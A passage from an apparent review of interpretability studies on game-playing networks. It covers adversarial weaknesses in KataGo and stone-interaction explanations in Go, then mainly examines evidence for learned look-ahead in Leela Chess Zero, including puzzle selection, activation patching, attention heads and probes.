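Tseng and colleagues used a transformer to test one part of Wu's explanation, that the weakness arises because convolutional networks pass information only between neighbouring points. A transformer can connect distant points in a single layer. They trained theirs by self-play to about the level of the best human players, and it had the same weakness. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, so the great length of some rings can't be the whole problem.

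They conclude that convolution is not the cause, which is right in that the error can occur without it. But a transformer can also learn to pass information from stone to stone, so double counting remains possible. They suggest that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose a bad rule. All the networks they attacked had learned by self-play, so this also remains to be tested.

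One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games, at 512 simulations, without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing, and a dead group came back to life. The team had started this adversary from an early stage of training so that it would explore more widely. The adversary found the weakness without anyone having to suspect it first, but Go players still had to explain it.

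### Explaining an evaluation by combinations of stones

Players' knowledge of good and bad shape is harder to turn into a hypothesis than a ladder or a ring. Players can often say that a stone is badly placed in relation to its neighbours, but they can seldom give a rule that covers every case. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) therefore started from KataGo's value network and asked players to interpret the results. *Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of ELF OpenGo, also did not use a list of concepts. It estimated which stones contributed to a new move's effect on the value network's output.

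Zhou and colleagues measure White's advantage as the log odds of a White win and choose ten stones on a board, five of each colour. They then remove these stones in every possible combination, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards, and record the network's output v for each. The interaction of two stones is

I(1, 2) = v(both) − v(only 1) − v(only 2) + v(neither).

If the four outputs were 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the interaction would be 0.4, which is the advantage that the stones provide together beyond what each adds alone. For a larger set S the formula is

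I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and |S| is the number of stones in S. This describes an AND relation, because the effect disappears if any stone in S is missing. The team added OR relations, where one stone from the set is enough.

For a typical board, between 100 and 250 interactions accounted for the network's output on all the versions with stones removed, and more than 90% of the possible interactions had little effect. The close match alone is little evidence that the network uses shapes, because any list of 1,024 numbers can be written exactly as a sum of such interactions. The small number of important interactions is better evidence, but the team's method adjusts the decomposition to make that number as small as possible. Applying the method to an untrained network would show how much of the simplicity comes from the adjustment. Many of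 the boards also have far more stones of one colour than the other, unlike any in a real game, and the team had to correct for the network's behaviour on them.

Even 100 interactions are too many for a person to learn from, so the team looked for combinations of stones that occurred in several of them. With guidance from professional players, they picked 50 combinations and calculated a score for each from the interactions that contained it. Some scores matched players' ideas about shape. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a combination lowered White's score, and the professionals agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other scores made no sense to the professionals. One combination of four stones scored 1.34 in White's favour, and replacing one of the four with another stone changed the score to 1.71 in Black's favour.

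Zhou and colleagues hope that players can learn new shapes from such cases. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol also confused professionals, so their confusion is not a good reason to dismiss these cases. But a strange score could just as easily come from the unnatural boards or from the way the method divides an interaction among its stones. The professionals' agreement with other scores is also weak evidence, because they were co-authors and interpreted the scores after seeing them. It would be more convincing if players who hadn't seen the scores predicted which of two combinations was better for White, or if players won games using a shape that had puzzled professionals.

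## Choosing chess puzzles that require calculation

A network can play good chess without looking ahead, because in many positions the best move is of a kind that is usually good, such as taking back a captured piece or moving an attacked queen to safety. A network that shows no look-ahead in these positions might still look ahead when it has to. Tests of look-ahead therefore need complex positions, which Campitelli and Gobet used in their tests of human players.

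Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple patterns fail but Leela still finds the right move, and they used a much smaller network to select them. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The puzzles came from Lichess, whose software extracts them from human games. In each, the player to move has an advantage that only one move keeps, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves, so the player has at least two moves to find.

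The small network, Little Demon 2, is a convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the network under study. The team dropped every puzzle in which this small network gave a probability above 10% to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. A network of this size can store only fairly simple patterns, so a move it rates highly probably doesn't require calculation. This filter removed most of the puzzles.

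The filter also removed some puzzles that a chess player would consider good tests of calculation, because it applies to the player's later moves as well as the first. Suppose that White gives up a queen and then has an obvious mate. The sacrifice makes sense only to someone who has foreseen the mate, but the filter drops the puzzle if Little Demon 2 can find the mating move once it is available. Such puzzles are probably common. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested language models on Lichess puzzles and found that the models were often most accurate on the last move.

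Jenner and colleagues then kept only the puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%. Their methods look for a particular future line inside the network. When Leela solves a puzzle, they can look for the correct continuation, but when it fails, it may have represented any of many wrong lines, and they wouldn't know which one to look for. Leela receives each position in the line as a separate input, so its probability for the 3rd move shows only that it would play the move once the first two were on the board, not that it looked ahead.

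In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Jenner and colleagues gave a stronger reason for this filter: if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line at all. The final version omits this argument, and later work counts against it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected thousands of puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer and then answers wrongly.

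The last filter requires Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. A reply that even this network prefers is probably obvious. If Black had three reasonable replies, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, and no probe could reliably predict the third move from the starting position. But the filter also excludes positions with several good defences, where a human player has to calculate several lines. The puzzles are therefore suited to testing look-ahead along one line, and much less to testing search.

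About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The team chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and did not adjust the thresholds to improve later results. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria again and obtained 23,601 positions.

### The knight sacrifice as an example

The puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 passed all the filters. White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black's king is on h8. When the knight moves to g6 and Black's h-pawn captures it, the fourth rank and the h-file are cleared, so the rook can give mate on h4. White's queen prevents the king from escaping to g8.

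Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela gives the knight move a probability of 70.7%, and no other move more than 6%. The puzzle is in the set, so Little Demon 2 must have given the knight move at most 10% and the pawn capture at least 50%. It must also have given the rook move at most 10%, although that move gives checkmate immediately. Beginners learn within weeks to look for a mate in one, so some of the puzzles may be difficult only for a very weak player.

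### Corrupted positions

For activation patching, each puzzle also needs a second, altered position, which Jenner and colleagues call corrupted. A large change to the board would alter activations almost everywhere and reveal little about look-ahead. A small change can also be unhelpful if it spoils the best move for an obvious reason, such as by adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands. The team wanted small changes whose importance doesn't become clear until a few moves later.

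The researchers first had to modify Leela, which normally receives the last eight positions of a game as input. An invented position has no history. Leaving the history blank usually made little difference, but it sometimes changed the output a lot, for unclear reasons. They therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with and without a history. The modified network plays as well as the original.

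For every puzzle, a program generated candidates by making one change at a time. It could add a pawn of either colour, remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square. After discarding illegal positions, it typically had a few hundred candidates, which then had to meet three conditions:

1. Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
2. Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. If the move started at 8%, for example, it must keep at least 6.6%.
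3. Leela's value estimate does not improve by more than 0.1, measured as the probability of a win minus that of a loss. Otherwise the original move might lose its appeal only because the change has put the opponent's queen where White can take it.

From the candidates that were left, the program chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least. It measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

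JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2,

where pᵢ is the probability of move i in the original position and qᵢ its probability in the corrupted one. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a network divided its probability 60–40 between two moves and the change made it 50–50, the divergence would be about 0.005. If the change made it 10–90, the divergence would be about 0.15.

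In the knight puzzle, the program changed h6. That square must be empty in the original position, because otherwise the rook on h4 could not check the king on h8. The corrupted position therefore has a piece on h6, which blocks the check, so the sacrifice loses a knight for nothing. A chess player who wanted to spoil this combination might well change the same square, but the program does this for thousands of puzzles without a player's help.

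But a network might respond to the piece on h6 without calculating anything. Giving up a knight on g6 to open the h-file is a familiar attacking idea, and a player who knows the idea will check whether the file is clear. A large network could have learned the whole combination as one pattern, with an empty h6 as part of it. The corrupted positions focus the test on whatever Leela responds to and Little Demon 2 does not, which could be look-ahead or a more detailed set of patterns.

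### Why so many of the puzzles involve sacrifices

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, compared with 47% in the original set. Jenner and colleagues explain that the player often sacrifices a piece, which the opponent then takes, and that sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network.

This explanation is plausible because putting a piece where the opponent can take it for nothing is usually a mistake. A network that has learned little more than this will give a sacrifice a low probability, so the puzzle will pass the first filter. The filter on the opponent's reply probably adds to the bias, since the most obvious reply to a sacrifice is to take the piece. Quiet moves, which neither capture nor give check, rarely leave the opponent with only one natural reply, so the filters probably exclude most of them, even though many players find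 them the hardest part of a combination to see.

Sandmann and colleagues count a line as a sacrifice only if the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. Two moves to the same square do not always meet this definition, because the player may have captured something of equal value first. By this stricter definition, just 26% of the puzzles that Leela solved in an ordinary sample of 10,000 involved a sacrifice.

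For a study of look-ahead, the bias is partly an advantage. A sacrifice is good only because of what follows it, so a player who has not seen the follow-up has little reason to make one. But the bias also affects any average over the puzzles. If an effect were 2.0 when the two target squares are the same and 1.0 when they differ (invented figures), the average would be 1.83 in the selected set but 1.47 in the original mix. Jenner and colleagues found stronger effects when the squares are the same, and they report the two groups separately. The smaller group still contains about 3,800 puzzles.

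The overlap also makes the results harder to interpret. When g6 is the target of both White's first move and Black's second, an effect on that square could come from either move. Researchers have to use puzzles where the two moves have different target squares to tell the effects apart.

### Whether a puzzle that is hard for a small network requires calculation

Little Demon 2 can fail a puzzle that does not require calculation. Leela has 280 times as many parameters, so it has room for many more patterns, including rare ones that the smaller network never learned. The two networks also differ in design. A small convolutional network may miss a rook's move across the board because it has too few layers to connect the squares, and Leela's attention heads do not have this limit. Some puzzles may therefore have passed the filter because they involve distant squares, not because they require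 looking ahead.

Jenner and colleagues used a small network, rather than human ratings, to judge how difficult each puzzle was. Lichess produces human ratings with Glicko-2, a rating system for players, by treating each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle. The small network measures more directly what is hard for a neural network and avoids the peculiarities of human players. This method also works in areas where no human ratings exist.

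These are good reasons, although human ratings predict difficulty for networks fairly well. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move Leela would choose at each layer, and at every layer it solved fewer puzzles as the human rating rose. The larger problem is that human ratings do not isolate calculation either. According to *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024), solving a puzzle requires a person to recognise patterns and tactical motifs as well as work through possible moves. A puzzle may have a high rating because its solution is long, or because the solution is short but looks strange.

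The depth to which a chess program must search to solve a puzzle is a better measure of how much calculation the puzzle requires. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) trained a network to compose puzzles and rewarded it for positions that strong engines solve and weak ones do not. The main component of the reward was the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. Stockfish's knowledge of chess stays the same as it searches deeper, whereas Little Demon 2 and Leela differ in what they have learned as well as in any ability to calculate. The measure is imperfect because Stockfish spends less effort on moves that look bad and may need extra depth to find a sacrifice that a person would consider at once. Researchers could still use it to check the selected puzzles. If the signs of look-ahead were stronger in puzzles that Stockfish solves only at greater depth, they would be harder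 to attribute to pattern recognition.

### What follows from keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves

Because the team kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, look-ahead may seem more common than it is. To take invented numbers, suppose that Leela looks ahead in 20% of the puzzles that are hard for Little Demon 2 and solves 90% of those, and that it solves 10% of the others by pattern alone. It then solves 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the hard puzzles with look-ahead and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% without it. Look-ahead would be present in 18/26, or 69%, of the puzzles that the team keeps. The same effect occurs whenever looking ahead helps to solve puzzles.

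Even clear results on these puzzles could not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, or how much of its playing strength depends on look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose unusually complex positions and that a broader answer would require knowing how look-ahead combines with simple rules of thumb.

Selecting puzzles this way does not make the test of Leela circular, because the filters use only the networks' outputs. A network that solved every puzzle by recognizing patterns, without storing a future move on a particular square or at all, could have passed the same filters.

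### Cruz's labels and the longer lines

Jenner and colleagues divided their puzzles by whether the first two target squares are the same. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this into a system of labels for lines of any length. Cruz numbers the target squares in order of first appearance and writes down the number for each move. In the knight puzzle, the moves go to g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. If all three moves go to different squares, the label is 123. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves to a new square and the player then moves there too, usually to capture. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves go to the same square. The pattern 121 hardly ever occurs, because the player's own piece is still on the first square. An M before the label means that the line ends in mate, and an N means that it does not. The knight puzzle ends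 in mate, so its full label is M112.

The labels ignore the pieces' starting squares, because Cruz found that these made no significant difference. The labels also separate lines of different lengths, whereas Jenner and colleagues would have grouped a five-move line labelled 11234 with the three-move 112 puzzles.

Ignoring the rules of chess, the number of possible patterns grows from 5 for three moves to 52 for five and 877 for seven. Even a large collection therefore has few puzzles per label, and Cruz mostly analyses labels with at least 50.

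Cruz reused the original puzzles for lines of three and five moves and created two further sets from about four million Lichess puzzles.

| Set | Puzzles | Conditions on the weak network | Conditions on Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | about 22,500 | at most 10% for every player move, at least 50% for the reply | at least 50% for every player move |
| Cruz, seven-move lines | about 2,200 | at most 20% for the 1st move | at least 50% for each of the first three moves |
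| Cruz, two alternative lines | 609 | at most 5% for the 1st move, at least 70% for the reply | at least 30% for each of two first moves, at least 70% for each of the next two moves in both lines |

Cruz says the original set used limits of 5% and 70% for the weak network, but Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%. The papers do not explain the difference.

Seven-move puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the conditions to get enough. The 7th move must land on a different square from the player's earlier moves, because otherwise patching could not separate its effect from theirs. But Leela does not have to find the 5th or 7th move, even after the earlier ones have been played, and the opponent's later replies do not have to be obvious. Therefore, if patching the 7th move's square has little effect, Leela may be unable to look that far ahead, or it may predict a different continuation.

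The set with alternative lines is meant to test whether Leela considers more than one line, a question the original filters left out. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela is undecided between two first moves but fairly sure how each line would continue. One line had to be the correct solution. Cruz excluded mates, because Leela seems to treat them differently, and required the player's four target squares to be distinct. The corrupted position also had to spoil both first moves, since a change that affected only one would favour the other. Only 609 of 4,062,423 puzzles met all the conditions.

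Labels in this set have six digits, three for each line. In a 123425 puzzle, the player moves to squares 1 and 3 in one line and to squares 4 and 5 in the other, while the opponent replies on square 2 in both. Cruz reports results for four patterns, each with between 36 and 111 puzzles.

The two first moves are not equally good, although Cruz describes them as roughly equal. A Lichess puzzle has only one winning move, so Leela's choice is between the solution and a mistake. In half to two-thirds of the puzzles, it also clearly favours one of the two. All three sets still lack positions in which a strong player would have to compare two good plans.

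## Testing Leela Chess Zero for look-ahead

Leela solves each of the selected puzzles without search, in a single pass through its network, and Jenner and colleagues compare two explanations for this. Leela may rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb about the current position. For example, a network can learn to play knight forks just from the arrangement of the pieces. Earlier research found that networks with a similar layered structure tend to add up the results of many short computations and improve their answer a little at each layer, which makes this explanation plausible. Alternatively, Leela may use look-ahead, which means that it represents a specific move it is likely to make later and that this representation affects the move it chooses now.

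### Where a future move could be

The guess that Leela stores a future move on the squares it involves comes from the last step of the policy, which gives a move from square s to square t the score

score(s → t) = a(**h**ₛ)ᵀ b(**h**ₜ),

where **h**ₛ and **h**ₜ are the final activations on the two squares, and a and b are small networks. If earlier layers treat future moves in a similar way, information about the rook's mate in the knight puzzle should be on h4, where the rook lands, or on d4, where it starts.

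The guess is testable because Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each square. Each of its 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, has 24 attention heads, and only these heads carry information from one square to another. A component called smolgen uses the whole board as input, but it only adjusts how strongly squares attend to each other. If h4 holds information about the mate, some head must carry it to the knight's starting square or to g6 before it can affect the knight move.

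In the knight puzzle, the knight on f4 also stands between the rook and h4, so the rook can't move there yet. If h4 turns out to matter, the reason can't be that Leela is evaluating the rook move as its next move.

### Replacing the activations on one square

In the altered version of the puzzle, a piece on h6 spoils the mate. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from this version into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 necessarily had the largest effect because it is the only square whose input differs. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the policy computes the knight move's score partly from that square. The middle layers were more informative, and there h4 had the largest effect.

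The same happened on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which divides the odds by about 6.6. For comparison, the team took the largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. These maxima averaged 0.55, which divides the odds by 1.7. This is a demanding comparison because the team chose the third move's square in advance, but selected the other square after the fact as the most important of 61.

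The average effect can hide a lot of variation between puzzles. Erik Jenner said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2024, *38.3*) that some of the selected puzzles show no effect at all. He had looked at several of these and thought each had a reasonable explanation, but conceded that this might not convince anyone else.

Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the test on 5,597 puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. 85.9% of the puzzles met this standard, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so a few extreme cases are unlikely to account for the average effect.

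### Why the opponent's reply seems not to matter

A player calculating the knight sacrifice has to include Black's reply, because the rook can't give mate until the pawn has left the h-file. Yet the square of the opponent's move had little effect of its own. In the knight puzzle, the reply and the first move both land on g6, but Jenner and colleagues also found no special effect in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Cruz found no such effect for the second or fourth move in any type of puzzle, although probes could decode both moves from the activations with high accuracy.

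Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the reply is usually obvious, because they selected puzzles where it would be. Second, losing information about the reply should not make the network rate the first move lower. In the knight puzzle, capturing the knight is Black's only way out of check, so a network that did not account for the capture would evaluate the knight move as checkmate.

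Patching may also be unable to detect this information, because it can only reveal something that differs between the two positions. With a piece on h6, Black's pawn still captures on g6, so activations that represent the capture could be nearly the same in both runs, and exchanging them would change little. A better test would alter the position so that Black has a different best reply. In a post about the paper, Jenner and colleagues mention an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not study it. Until someone does, it remains possible that Leela links the sacrifice to the mate without computing the moves in between, which would be more like recognising a familiar combination than calculating one.

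### The attention head L12H12

If information about the mate is on h4 in the middle layers and affects g6 in the late ones, some component must move it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

An attention head computes a new list of numbers for each square i,

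**o**ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ,

where **v**ⱼ is what the head reads from square j and the weight Aᵢⱼ determines how much of it reaches square i. With 64 squares, there are 4,096 weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, which in the knight puzzle means from h4 to g6. The team describes this as moving information "backward in time".

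They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights.

The same figure means that cutting the connection caused a drop of less than 1.5 in most puzzles. One reason is that other heads can carry the same information. Sandmann and colleagues examined 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still Leela's first choice just before the last layer. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and cutting the corresponding connection in another head, L13H3, as well raised this to 44.4%.

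Their control is also better than the original because, instead of only removing the other 4,095 weights together, they removed the largest of them, which is closer in size to the weight under test. This displaced the correct move in just 5.8% of the puzzles, or 7.5% when they did it in both heads. The size of the predicted weight alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

In the knight puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues found that from layer 4 to layer 8 Leela would choose a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The knight move takes the lead at layer 9 with 14.7%, then rises to 35.3% at layer 11 and 53.1% at layer 12. This timing fits the idea that the network connects the sacrifice with the mate in these layers. But the knight move was already well ahead before L12H12 had any influence, so that head can't be the only connection.

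### Heads that follow the pieces

Knowing that a rook will land on h4 is of little use without knowing what it will do there. By inspecting attention weights in random positions, Jenner and colleagues found what they call piece movement heads, in which each square attends mainly to the squares that one type of piece could reach from it. They found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads are not very surprising, because Leela's input already encodes, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. More interestingly, Leela might use them for pieces that have not yet arrived on a square.

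To test this, the team took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and cut every connection leading out of the square where that piece lands, except the one to the square it comes from. Leela could then still represent the move but would have trouble computing its consequences. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting h4 off from every square but d4 in the rook heads, so Leela should fail to detect that a rook on h4 gives check. The actual experiment used only puzzles with longer lines, because the third move had to have consequences worth computing.

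In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Making the same cuts in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect. Because the effect requires both the right square and the right kind of piece, general damage to the network is a poor explanation. The effect is also far more widespread than that of L12H12, though the intervention is larger. The experiment cannot show whether Leela represents the board after two moves, because a network that had only learned to check whether a rook on h4 would attack the king could use the same connections.

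### Reading the third move with a probe

The experiments so far show that something important is on the third move's square, but not that it identifies the move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find that square. For each square y, the probability that the third move lands there is

P(y) = softmaxᵧ(**h**(y)ᵀ**U**ᵀ**V** **h**(t₁) + c),

where **h**(y) holds the activations on y, t₁ is the target of the first move, and training chooses the tables **U** and **V** and the constant c. The softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities that add up to 1. This probe is called bilinear because it multiplies the activations of two squares together, and its form copies the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. A second probe of the same form uses the target square to predict where the moving piece starts.

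The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe can't simply be solving the puzzles itself. Sandmann and colleagues obtained 90% when they repeated the experiment.

Such a high score is possible because each selected puzzle has one predictable line. Like any probe result, this is a correlation, and Jenner told Filan that it would be very unclear how to interpret it on its own. The team had tried removing the probe's direction from the activations, which often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of a similar kind. It would be much more convincing to add the direction for a different future move and see Leela switch to the first move that prepares it. Jenner said the team had no such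 results.

### Longer lines and different types of puzzle

Cruz applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the fifth move's square reduced the log odds of the first move in most types of puzzle, though by very different amounts. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably close to the limit of this network's look-ahead.

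The effect is largest when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. It is smaller when all three moves go to different squares, and smallest when the player's second move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to. The same order holds for the fifth move, relative to the two moves before it, and to some extent for the seventh.

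The heads differ even more across puzzle types. In three-move puzzles of type 112, patching L12H12 reduced the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head. It mattered less in the other types. Puzzles in which all three moves land on one square depended more on two heads in layer 11, and in types 122 and 123 no head stood out. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in mate, while L12H17 was more important in longer lines without mate.

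This is some evidence against the idea that Leela has one general procedure for looking ahead, because such a procedure should carry information from the third move to the first whether or not the opponent captures in between. Jenner and colleagues had already noticed the problem when they separated their puzzles by whether the first two moves land on the same square. When the squares differ, cutting the predicted connection in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the others, the reverse of the overall result. The squares are the same in 83% of their puzzles, so the overall figures for L12H12 mostly describe sacrifices.

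L12H12 may have specialised in sacrifices because they depend heavily on the follow-up. In other puzzle types, patching the third move's square still has an effect, so Leela probably uses information from that square too. Many heads may each carry a small share of it.

Cruz found one sign that the mechanism is more general than a list of sacrifices. In puzzles of type 11223, the player sacrifices or exchanges on one square, then on another, and finally moves to a third. L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves, as though it treats the later sacrifice like an immediate one. Some types, such as 12334, don't fit this rule, and many of the puzzle sets are small.

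L12H12 acts once in each pass and reads all the squares at the same time, so it cannot carry a result from the fifth move to the third and then carry the updated result to the first. A later head could do the second step, but the direct connection from the fifth move to the first suggests that Leela at least partly skips the intermediate moves rather than working back through the line one move at a time.

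### What a large store of patterns would predict

The main objection to the look-ahead explanation came from a chess player who commented on the post by Jenner and colleagues. The commenter thinks Leela may have learned "multi-move patterns", and illustrates this with the knight puzzle. In this account, a network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. The sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 or a knight on g2 that guards h4, and the network gradually learns these exceptions. Eventually it can recognize exactly when the combination works without ever having played it through.

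Such a network would pass most of the tests above. The pattern requires h4 to be safe for the rook, so damaging h4 would make the sacrifice less probable. Some attention head would have to carry that information to g6. A probe could learn to associate the pattern with a rook move to h4. The commenter argues that the tests show that the network contains the necessary information, which we could already infer from its correct answers, and that the real question is how the information got there.

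Human players know from experience the difference between recognizing a move and calculating it. In a fast game, the commenter would check the conditions for the knight sacrifice and play it instantly, without calculating, as de Groot's account of masters would lead us to expect. The example puzzle is therefore a poor test of look-ahead, even for a person.

Jenner replied that patterns and calculation are the ends of a continuous spectrum. A network might learn the combination only for these exact squares. It might also recognise the mirror image on the other side of the board, or learn that the h-pawn can't safely capture on g6 whatever piece lands there. The more it generalises in this way, the closer it gets to an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are active in a wide range of positions.

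The commenter answered that the objection doesn't need a sharp boundary, only that some networks at the pattern end would produce the same results. That is a fair point about the main result, which comes from patching the third move's square, but it is less persuasive about the rest of the evidence taken together. The probe uses the same set of about 49,000 weights for every pair of squares and works on puzzles outside its training set. If Leela stored each combination differently, a single probe of this size would probably not do so well. Leela therefore seems to have a common format for "a later move lands here", which a pure list of patterns would not need.

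The test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles and contain the same popular combinations. It would be more informative to train the probe on puzzles where the third move is a rook move and test it on puzzles where it is a bishop move, or to train it on puzzles without mates and test it on puzzles with them. If accuracy stayed high, that would be strong evidence for a common format.

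As a more direct test, the commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but leaving one type of combination out of the examples of mates. The network would still learn to play the moves of that combination. If it looks ahead, it could follow them to the end and recognise the mate, even though its examples of mates included none of that type. If it relies on patterns, it should fail. Jenner expected a network to succeed with a narrow type of combination whether or not it looked ahead, and was unsure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. The two would therefore have interpreted some results differently. No published study appears to have run the experiment.

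Leela's low value estimate before a winning move is only weak evidence against look-ahead. A person who has calculated a forced mate knows that the game is won. In the puzzles that Leela solves, Sandmann and colleagues found that it gives the player an average winning probability of 63.0% before the correct move and 88.6% after it. However, the estimate before the move also reflects the risk that Leela will play the wrong one. When the team averaged the estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, the result was 70.4%. Most of the gap between 63.0% and 88.6% therefore comes from the probability that the policy gives to other moves.

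These findings all concern unusually tactical positions. In the same discussion, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though the team had not measured this. Early experiments on puzzles that a weak network could also solve gave small, noisy effects. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler rules often determine the move, in which case removing the look-ahead makes no difference.

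### Look-ahead along one line, and search

A network can look ahead without searching. It might examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a generally safe move, without ever comparing two lines as a search must. The original experiments used puzzles with a single best line and did not test whether Leela compares lines. They also can't show whether Leela works backward from a possible mate to moves that prepare it, or forward from candidate moves to a good continuation of each.

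Cruz used 609 puzzles with two plausible lines to try to test whether Leela compares lines. When Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more probable. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers several lines and switches to the alternative when one fails.

Some of this effect follows automatically because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Leela gives the first moves of the two lines 50% and 40%, and all other moves 10% together. If a patch reduces the second move's weight to a quarter of its original value and leaves the other scores unchanged, the first line's move rises from 50% to 71%, an increase of 0.92 in log odds. This can happen without the network comparing the lines. The result does suggest that Leela represents future moves from both lines in the same pass, which the original study had not shown. But the samples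 are small, and the effects are smaller than in the puzzles with one line.

An unpublished trial that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to testing a comparison. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to mate. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. A search should behave this way, because a player needs only one winning line. The trial also avoids the problem with probabilities, since the value estimate doesn't divide a fixed total between moves. Jenner said it was hard to find enough suitable puzzles for a proper experiment.

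Cruz also built positions by hand with two ways to force mate. In these, L12H12 connected the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, as expected, but it also connected squares across the two lines. A search program would normally keep the lines separate, because a follow-up to one first move may be useless after another. Cruz saw little sign of this mixing in the puzzles with two ordinary lines. L12H12 may respond to squares that commonly go together in mating attacks, whether or not they belong to the same line. A handful of artificial positions isn't enough to tell whether it does, especially as Leela didn't always choose a mate in them.

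Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced sparse features in a newer Leela network and found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. If each computation takes account of what would follow its move, Leela could compare lines by scoring every first move and preferring the one with the highest score. Whether this counts as search depends on how much of each line the network works out before scoring the move.

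## Puzzles that Leela solves internally and then answers wrongly

Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that it gets wrong, and found thousands in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, they described this as a sign that Leela's choice of move doesn't settle smoothly from layer to layer. In a much longer version from November 2026, they argue that Leela computes the winning move by look-ahead, and that its last layers then override it because those layers favour safe play.

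### Reading a move from every layer

Leela produces move probabilities only at the end of its 15 layers. To find out which move an earlier layer favours, the team switched off the layers after it. Every layer computes two outputs, one from its attention heads and one from a small network, and each output updates the activations by the rule

**h** ← LayerNorm(2.34 **h** + output),

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard size. To read layer 8, the team set all outputs from layer 9 onwards to zero, so that the remaining layers only rescaled the activations. The policy's last step then scored the legal moves as usual. The method adapts the logit lens, which comes from research on language models.

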